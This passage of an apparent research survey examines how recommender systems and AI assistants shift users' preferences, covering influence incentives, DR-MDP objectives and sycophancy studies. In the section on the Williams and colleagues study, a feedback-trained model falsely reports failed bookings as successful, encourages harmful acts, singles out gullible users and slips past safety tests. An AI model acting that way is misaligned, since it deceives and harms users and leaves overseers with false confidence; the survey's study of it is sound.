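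They then measured what share of ratings showed signs of the recommender's influence. The share was 4–5% for Jester, a collection of joke ratings that they describe as free of feedback, 27% for Netflix, and 28–38% for three versions of the film site MovieLens. But these datasets differ in many other ways. For example, Jester covers at most 140 jokes and Netflix nearly 17,000 titles. MusicLab offers a closer comparison, with 48 songs and about 7,000 listeners in each condition. The share was 15.1% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song and 10.7% when they couldn't. It was expected to be higher when they could see the counts, but the 10.7% suggests that the method can flag about a tenth of ratings even with no recommender or download count.

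The model also assumes that the reader's true preferences, R_true, stay fixed while the recommender runs. It could separate those preferences from the recommender's effect on the recorded choices by discounting clips that the reader picked only because the app promoted them. But it has no term for a liking that the clips created.

A later method has a similar weakness. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, treat the previous recommender as a hidden cause of the recorded behaviour and train a model to separate its effects from users' preferences. They assume that the hidden cause is independent of the user. This is reasonable for a promotion shown to everybody but not for a personalised feed, which depends on the user by design.

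### Simulating how preferences would have developed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences. The method allows preferences to change in response to what people see.

The first step is to learn a model of users from past interactions. For each user, the data show which lists of items the recommender offered and which item the user picked from each. A neural network takes this history as input and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have next. Because the data record choices but not preferences, the logistic choice model turns those probabilities into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices.

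In the second step, the model simulates how a user's preferences might change under the new recommender, which the user has never used. It estimates the user's current preference, draws a list from the recommender, simulates a choice from that list, adds the list and the choice to the history, and estimates the preference again. Repeating this many times gives a range of paths the preferences might take.

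The third step is to simulate a comparison path. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues want to know how someone's preferences would evolve if they could see and consider all the available content. As a rough substitute, they use a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

Finally, Carroll and colleagues score the items that users picked under the new recommender against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at that point, their initial preferences, and their "natural" preferences, which are those they would have developed with random recommendations. If the first score is high and the others are low, users like what they are getting only because the recommender has changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat the initial and natural preferences as a safe region, and penalise a recommender for leaving it by training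 on the sum of all three scores instead of the first alone.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. One kind of recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the other used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. These were the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
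|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained 31% more engagement than the immediate one by driving users' preferences to one part of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, users would have got no value from what they were now choosing. The immediate recommender, which did not plan ahead, moved their preferences in the same direction but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both comparison paths but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, a loss the paper calls slight, though a company might disagree.

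Those figures rely on the simulated users' true rules of change, which a real company wouldn't know. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommenders with their learned model instead, the penalised version still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model greatly overestimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's score by natural preferences, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09.

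The method also depends on varied data. The training records came from a mixture of recommenders, so similar users had seen different things, a variation missing from the reader's log. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences, since users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle. The test therefore shows that the method can detect this kind of influence where it exists, but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders influence preferences in undesirable ways.

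### How exposure might change liking

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users shift towards preferences they expect will be easier to satisfy. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that rules for how preferences change should come from effects psychologists have observed, and they turn three of these effects into formulas. In each formula, π_t is a list of numbers representing the person's preferences, v_t represents the item shown, and γ sets the speed of change.

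The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

π_(t+1) = π_t + γ(v_t − π_t)

Each item moves the person's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards it, whether or not they enjoyed it. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of how attractive a product's proportions were by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

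In operant conditioning, a person's preferences move towards an item that turns out better than they expected and away from one that turns out worse. The bigger the difference, the more their preferences move. Their expectations are a weighted average of their past ratings, so a feed that keeps pleasing them also raises their expectations for the next item.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for any change in enjoyment to fade. In the model, preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the recommender shows. In the studies that Curmei and colleagues review, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into listening, and people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

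More clips might make the reader fonder of clips, bore him, or have no lasting effect, so an engineer can't assume that exposure always creates liking. The simulations suggest how to distinguish these effects. Under mere exposure, ratings stayed fairly steady even as the recommended content changed. Under operant conditioning, interest in one type of content rose and collapsed, then rose for another type. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature, which may mean that their formula for operant conditioning is wrong. They didn't test any of the three models on real users.

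They also designed a recommender that keeps pushing users in whatever direction their preferences last moved. When users' preferences shifted with what they were shown, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the diversity of what people consumed, because it led them through the whole range of content. A company that tracked only those two measures would see an improvement but could not tell that it came from changing its users' preferences.

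The amount of randomness in a recommender may affect how much it changes people's preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes preferences are fixed, even though its recommendations pull users towards the items it shows. The more it favoured items it already expected to do well, the more it could polarise users' preferences. Trying other items reduces that risk, and choosing them at random also provides the data needed to measure the recommender's influence.

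### What counts as "without the system"

Ashton and Franklin think that Carroll and colleagues were right to penalise the wrong kind of shift but chose a poor way to identify it. A comparison with random recommendations ignores whether people welcome the change. Either Ashton or Franklin, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. If a recipe app changed that taste, the method would penalise the change as a departure from the natural path. They conclude that causal analysis can't separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones without knowledge of people's meta-preferences.

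A random feed changes people too, so on purely causal grounds it is also an arbitrary baseline. In Curmei and colleagues' simulation of mere exposure, users with random feeds drifted towards the middle of the range and ended up with no strong preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, natural preferences drifted in the opposite direction from the recommenders' push.

The result also depends on what the platform stocks. Suppose that the reader's taste is a number from −1 (only articles) to +1 (only clips), that he starts at −0.6, and that he follows the mere-exposure formula with γ at 0.1. After ten clips in a row, he would be at +0.44. The app's influence on him depends on the comparison:

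| What the app is compared with | Where he would have been | Influence of the app |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preference | −0.60 | 1.04 |
| Ten random items, half of them clips | −0.21 on average | 0.65 |
| Ten random items, 90% of them clips | +0.31 on average | 0.13 |

In the last row, an article reader becomes a clip watcher even on the "natural" path. A company could make its recommender look almost harmless on this measure by filling its catalogue with clips.

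The alternative baselines also have problems. Using a person's initial preferences treats every change as suspect, including those that come with age or experience. Another baseline is what the person would have preferred had they never used the system. Ashton and Franklin report that serving people according to those preferences removes a recommender's incentive to manipulate them, but someone still has to estimate the preferences. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows is an easy baseline to provide, but an earlier recommender may have suggested those accounts.

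Users could choose the comparison themselves. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. No single default would suit both groups, and heavy users may like algorithmic feeds partly because they use them so much.

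Ashton and Franklin propose that the recommender consult people about their preferences. It could warn them how an item might change them, as film classifications warn viewers about content, or show them its estimate of what they like and let them correct it. They concede that a recommender might then influence people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, instead.

A random feed is still useful as a comparison. The difference between the preferences people develop with it and with another feed is a causal effect, and a company can report that effect as long as it says which feeds it compared. But calling one of the feeds natural doesn't show that people would be better off with the preferences it produces.

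### Experiments with displayed ratings

The simplest experiments on people change one number on a screen. In *Is seeing believing?*, a 2003 conference paper, Cosley, Lam and colleagues expected recommenders to affect opinions because people tend to conform. They had people re-rate films. People largely repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but their new ratings moved towards the predicted rating when the system displayed one.

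This experiment measured the opinions people stated while rating films from memory, so those who were unsure may have taken the prediction as a hint. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt and colleagues addressed that possibility by studying preferences at the time of consumption, when people didn't have to rely on memory. The displayed ratings still affected the ratings people gave.

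Both papers describe an immediate effect on ratings, which may not be an effect on enjoyment. Someone who sees "4.5 stars" before hearing a joke may find it funnier, or may find it no funnier but still rate it higher. Bockstedt's experiments with jokes give some evidence for the second explanation. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* reports that participants saw the system's prediction of whether they would love or hate a joke, either as a score out of five or on a graphic scale from "hate it" to "love it". The score biased their ratings more than the graphic did. Both displays conveyed roughly the same prediction, so part of the bias probably came from having a number to copy.

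Even a bias that changes only people's ratings, and not their preferences, harms a recommender, because the system stores the shifted rating as evidence of what the person likes. Cosley and colleagues warned that such ratings may be less useful for making recommendations to others.

### Experiments with whole feeds

Randomised feed experiments last longer and come closer to answering what people would be like without the system. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran one on X without the company's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. They surveyed 4,965 people before and after, and recorded their behaviour on the platform.

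Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their opinions on current issues more conservative. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

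Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed because people kept following them. Those users' chronological feeds were therefore different from what they would have been without the algorithm.

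Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little political effect from switching the algorithm off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those studies couldn't show whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. So finding no change after removing a system doesn't show that the system never had an influence.

The asymmetry has another possible explanation. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The effect of switching it on was therefore estimated from the other quarter, about 1,200 people, many of whom had presumably chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomised which feed people used during the experiment but not which they had used before it, so this group may have been easier to influence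 than the rest.

A 2025 experiment changed X feeds more selectively, reordering posts so that people saw less content expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The News Minute reports that feelings towards political opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, a change that the researchers said would normally take about three years. The experiment measured attitudes, and it shows that the order of posts can affect them even when the platform stays the same.

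Experiments on individual users also leave out part of a platform's influence. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. Comparing two users of the same platform can show how a feed affects one person, but not what that person would have read if nobody's feed had been ranked.

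The X experiment measured political attitudes for seven weeks, along with behaviour such as engagement and whom people followed. Neither the attitudes nor the behaviour is quite a preference between kinds of content. For example, people may follow an activist because they have come to enjoy the posts, or only to monitor what the activist says.

The reading app could measure such a preference more directly. It could randomly give some readers more clips for two months, then return everyone to the same feed and offer both groups the same choices between articles and clips. If the share of articles readers choose has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, 250 readers in each group would give the app an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. If the groups still differed when the app repeated the offers six months later, the difference would be hard to attribute to a passing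 mood or to what readers had just been watching.

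## What a system should optimise when it can change the user's preferences

A company that knows how its app influences people can take this into account when it trains the app. Training requires a score, and an app that can change its users can raise its score either by giving them what they already want or by changing their preferences to match what it offers.

### A decision process with changing rewards

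Engineers often use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe a system that acts repeatedly. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, by adding the person's cognitive state. This covers everything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. A DR-MDP has five parts:

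- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

Each reward function scores every step, including steps the person goes through in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent how someone who is not being manipulated views a future in which they are manipulated and happy.

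Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. The developer then has to choose an objective, a rule for scoring a whole course of events, because the mathematics doesn't determine one. After choosing, the developer can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rewards the two actions as follows:

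| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers score the system by Bob's reactions at the time. The first piece of conspiracy content costs 100, because natural Bob is the one who reacts to it. Each later piece earns 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, the totals are

always do nothing: 10H

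always show conspiracy content: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

With a horizon of two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and converting Bob scores 0. With three steps, converting him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. With ten steps, the scores are 800 and 100. Natural Bob would have scored those ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000.

The system has an influence incentive at any horizon longer than two steps, meaning that every best policy makes Bob's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. The definition concerns only which policies score best, so a change counts even if it is an unintended side effect.

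A score of −100 may be too mild if natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. He could score the first piece of content so low that no later gains would make up for it. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob. This assumption can lead a system to do something that no version of the person wants. For example, a person might give 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced but, once influenced, give them 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, because the influenced person gives higher scores to both options.

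Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to describe both Bob's case and Diana's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with influenced Diana but not with influenced Bob, although others would find the nudging paternalistic. A rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike, so it cannot discount influenced Bob's opinion without also discounting influenced Diana's. To treat them differently, a developer needs information that the model leaves out, such as how the system brings about the change.

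### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and two more of their examples help show where these fail. Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. In the other example, a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Users like clickbait at first, but it soon leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations.

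In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. The person starts in state θ_0, is in state θ_t at step t, and ends in state θ_H. The sums run over all the steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Practice it resembles | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
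| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | RLHF, if each word counts as a step | Converts Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Learning a user's reward function once and then training on it | Keeps Bob converted if he starts that way; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) × R(θ, t), where P_noop is the probability if the system does nothing | Scoring a recommender by estimated "natural" preferences | Makes Derek a poet; can favour clickbait |
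| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would if the system did nothing | None | Never nudges Diana |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t), for one step at a time | Most recommenders in use; RLHF, if each reply counts as a step | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), for one chosen state θ* | Correcting people's choices for known biases | Makes Derek a poet if θ* is his ambitious state |
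| ParetoUD | Σ R(θ, t) at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no gain left that costs no θ anything | None | Never nudges Diana |

Final reward is the most permissive of influence. If the system shows Bob one piece of conspiracy content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and later values that step at 100. If it does nothing, he later values the step at 10.

The resemblances to real practice are loose, and Carroll and colleagues concede that they depend on simplifying assumptions. RLHF appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, annotators judge a reply after it has influenced their beliefs, so training can favour flattery, false confidence or hiding information. If each reply is a step, RLHF is myopic, because training doesn't account for how one reply affects the user's reaction to the next. In practice, the training data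 mix the judgements of many people in many moods, which makes RLHF closer to a privileged reward, except that nobody deliberately chose the privileged θ*.

### Why initial preferences are not a neutral choice

Optimising initial reward can lock a person into the preferences they had when the system learned them, though a developer might expect a system that ignores later preferences to have no reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he returns to his natural state, the best policy is to convert him again, whatever he now wants. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since he will ask for more conspiracy content as long as he is a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought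 when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Optimising initial reward can also push a person away from their initial preferences. Ambitious Derek gives a high score to a future in which he writes poetry, so the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep him writing. The poet gives each further step −10, but initial reward counts only ambitious Derek's scores. Scoring the system by Derek's natural preferences doesn't help either. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones.

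### Short and long horizons

Bob's system leaves him alone when it plans only one or two steps ahead, which suggests keeping horizons short. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, for settings without chance events in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step can be higher in the second state than the best average in the first, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in making the change is limited but the gain keeps accumulating. For example, if changing someone loses 500 points in total and then gains one point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 500 steps.

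A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, but not clickbait, which gets the click in a single step and does its damage later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could reward a system for building addictive habits, although it is unclear whether real recommenders have learned to do this.

Influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, a system earns 1 point per step if it leaves a person alone. If it influences them, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third step and one point less in each step after that.

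| Horizon | Total from leaving the person alone | Total from influencing them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. The paper also constructs an artificial case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and never at an even one. So a developer can't assume a horizon is safe because a slightly shorter or longer one was.

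It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Each choice looks myopic, but the length of a session depends on the videos the recommender picks later. When the company retrains the recommender on new data, its predictions reflect its own latest behaviour, and it then picks videos that do better given that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions, many rounds of retraining would lead to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Real predictions contain errors and audiences change, so it isn't known how close real recommenders come to that policy.

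### Approval from every possible self

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence only if every version of the person would accept it. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged throughout by cognitive state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

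The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from among these policies, meaning no other would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Each version compares policies only by its own scores, so nobody has to decide how many of natural Bob's points equal one of influenced Bob's.

The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't favour one career over the other, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how a system should choose between them.

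In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob loses 110 points whenever the system shows him conspiracy content instead of doing nothing, so he rejects every policy that ever shows it. That result seems right, but tired Diana rejects every nudge for the same reason.

The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more powerful, because the user would have to approve of an action in every cognitive state the system could produce. If an assistant could make a user hate vegetables, it could recommend vegetables only if the user would still approve after coming to hate them. Inaction always passes the test, so it may soon be the only option the rule allows.

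ParetoUD also has the problem of choosing a baseline. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline that counts as doing nothing, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Keeping a taste where it started

Another option is to reward a recommender for leaving people's tastes as it found them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out how a recommender could do this. A person's taste p and an item q are again lists of numbers, this time scaled so that only their directions matter, and the match between them, p · q, is the person's liking for the item. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the person sees the item, their taste becomes

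p_(t+1) ∝ p_t + η_t (p_t · q_t) q_t

where η_t measures how impressionable the person is, and the symbol ∝ means that the result is rescaled to its original length. Liked content pulls taste towards itself, and disliked content pushes taste away. In the mere-exposure model, by contrast, everything a person sees pulls their taste closer.

If a recommender keeps showing the same item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the user's taste and the item by 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 60°, the user's liking rises from 0.50 to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender can therefore earn near-perfect ratings in the long run by finding anything the user slightly likes and repeating it. If it picks the best-liked item for each user, everyone who starts near a given item ends up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety "mode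 collapse".

They therefore propose a different reward, p_t · p_0, which is highest when the person's present taste matches their initial one. Always showing the item closest to the initial taste does badly by this measure, because unless the match is exact, the person's taste moves to the item. That item is also the one that scores highest by the person's initial preferences, so maximising initial reward can change a person's taste.

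A random mix of items can do better. If the recommender shows item i with probability α_i, the average effect of the mix depends on the matrix

M = Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ

Under suitable conditions, the person's taste converges to the matrix's dominant eigenvector, which is the direction the mix reinforces most strongly. The recommender therefore chooses the probabilities so that this direction matches the person's initial taste.

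Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally. The catalogue has jazz-leaning songs 30° to one side of his taste and folk-leaning songs 30° to the other, and the recommender plays each kind half the time. This mix reinforces his original taste with a strength of 0.75 and the direction at right angles to it with a strength of 0.25. Because the first is stronger, the mix tends to bring him back if he drifts towards jazz. If the catalogue contained only pure jazz and pure folk, each 45° from his taste, both strengths would be 0.5. A chance run of jazz would then shift his taste, and the mix would not tend to shift it back.

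The method needs a catalogue with suitable items, and it needs to know the person's initial taste or infer it from reactions while the taste is already changing. The proof also assumes that people become less impressionable over time, with η_t equal to η/(t + s), and it guarantees that

1 − (p_t · p_0)² ≤ 4e²(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t)

with high probability. Since 4e² is about 30 and the left side can never exceed 1, the guarantee is empty until the person has seen about 29 times s items. The result is therefore better evidence that such a mix can exist than that it would work on real listeners.

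It is also doubtful whether a fixed taste is worth having. Dean and Morgenstern present stationary preferences as a form of non-manipulation, but tastes in their model change only in response to recommendations, whereas real people's tastes also change for other reasons. If a teenager's taste in music would have changed by the time she was 20, then under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an app that held it in place would be influencing her. The same mathematics can make taste converge to other directions if the catalogue has suitable items, so a company could change the target to lead listeners towards whichever music earned it the most.

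Keeping a user's taste fixed is still better than having it converge on the nearest item in a catalogue, a change nobody wanted for its own sake. It seems a reasonable default for a music app whose listeners haven't asked for anything else, but it would defeat the purpose of a therapy chatbot or a tutor, which people use in order to change.

### What systems trained on approval have learned

An influence incentive shows which behaviour would score best, but training may never find that behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they trained it towards conversations that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down, and then collected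 new conversations. They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
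- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent them. In the advice setting, the model gained by changing what users decided to do, much as Bob's system gains by converting him, though Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the users already had the harmful desire and the model only encouraged it.

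In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

Attempts to prevent the manipulation had limited success. Mixing in safety training barely reduced it but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

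The researchers designed the users' feedback, so the study shows what a model can learn if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do so.

Assistants can be sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, even when nobody trained them to be manipulative. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a test called ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model protects a user's self-image. On average, eleven models did this 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they supported whichever side the user took. The ELEPHANT study also found that preference datasets, the human comparisons that developers use for training, reward this behaviour.

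Flattery also appears to change the people who receive it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves more intelligent and empathetic. They also rated the agreeable replies higher and were more willing to use such a model again. *SWAY* (2026) describes other studies in which sycophantic models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

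If those findings hold up, flattery changes users' attitudes and earns higher ratings, so training on ratings would reward a system for changing their attitudes. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve their users' well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering.

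But rewards for approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at successive stages of training. Each base model had learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then taught it to imitate example replies, and preference training taught it to favour replies that scored better in comparisons. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. These are the average sycophancy scores of the three models:

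| Type of sycophancy | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the rise in the last two kinds of sycophancy came from instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training but by 11.7 points in the later stage, which rewarded correctness instead of approval.

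These results weaken the argument that sycophancy shows systems learning to exploit people's approval. They don't rule it out, since the example replies used in instruction tuning may have come from writers or assistants who were trying to please. Yang and colleagues also studied models trained on fixed sets of comparisons, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new feedback after every round, which gives a model many more chances to learn what particular users will reward.

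*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of new information, including a user's opinion. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user within the same prompt, models more often sided with the source. We would expect the opposite if models were only trying to please the user.

If that explanation is right, reducing sycophancy could make assistants worse for users whose preferences change. The paper warns that interventions against sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general, and assistants already tend to miss what a life event implies about a user's preferences. A better test would separate justified agreement with a user's claim from unjustified agreement. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), attempts this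 by labelling each claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is. An assistant should usually accept a user's report that she now prefers short answers, but not her claim that a medicine is safe.

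## Which of a person's preferences has authority when they change

Alice once told her assistant to refuse to order her fast food. If the assistant correctly infers that she now wants some, it still has to decide whether to order it. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority. Philosophers and economists have given several answers, mostly about how people should choose for themselves or how governments may steer citizens. All of these answers are harder to apply to an assistant, because it may have helped produce the preference it then serves.

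### What the person wants now

The simplest answer is that Alice's present preference counts, so the assistant should order the food. She is an adult, and nobody has a better claim to decide what she eats, including the person she was last spring. People usually treat one another this way. For example, a waiter brings the soup when a customer changes their order from fish to soup.

But a present preference can be a poor guide to a choice that takes effect later. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet most early in the week but dark chocolate most on Fridays, so he should ask for chocolate. A defender of present preferences can reply that Pettigrew wants to enjoy his ice cream on both days, and that only the flavour he enjoys most changes. Pettigrew accepts this reply for tastes. It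 also explains the flaw in his brother's reasoning that he didn't want to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

The reply works less well for values. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation would suit her better now. But police training would probably make her value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. If Aneri always wants the same thing, a life that she endorses at the time, then she should accept any change in her values, however drastic, that leaves her a little more satisfied. Pettigrew doubts that a person with that attitude would really value anything.

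An assistant that followed present preferences would order Alice's food even if its own soothing had made her want it.

### What the person would want with more knowledge

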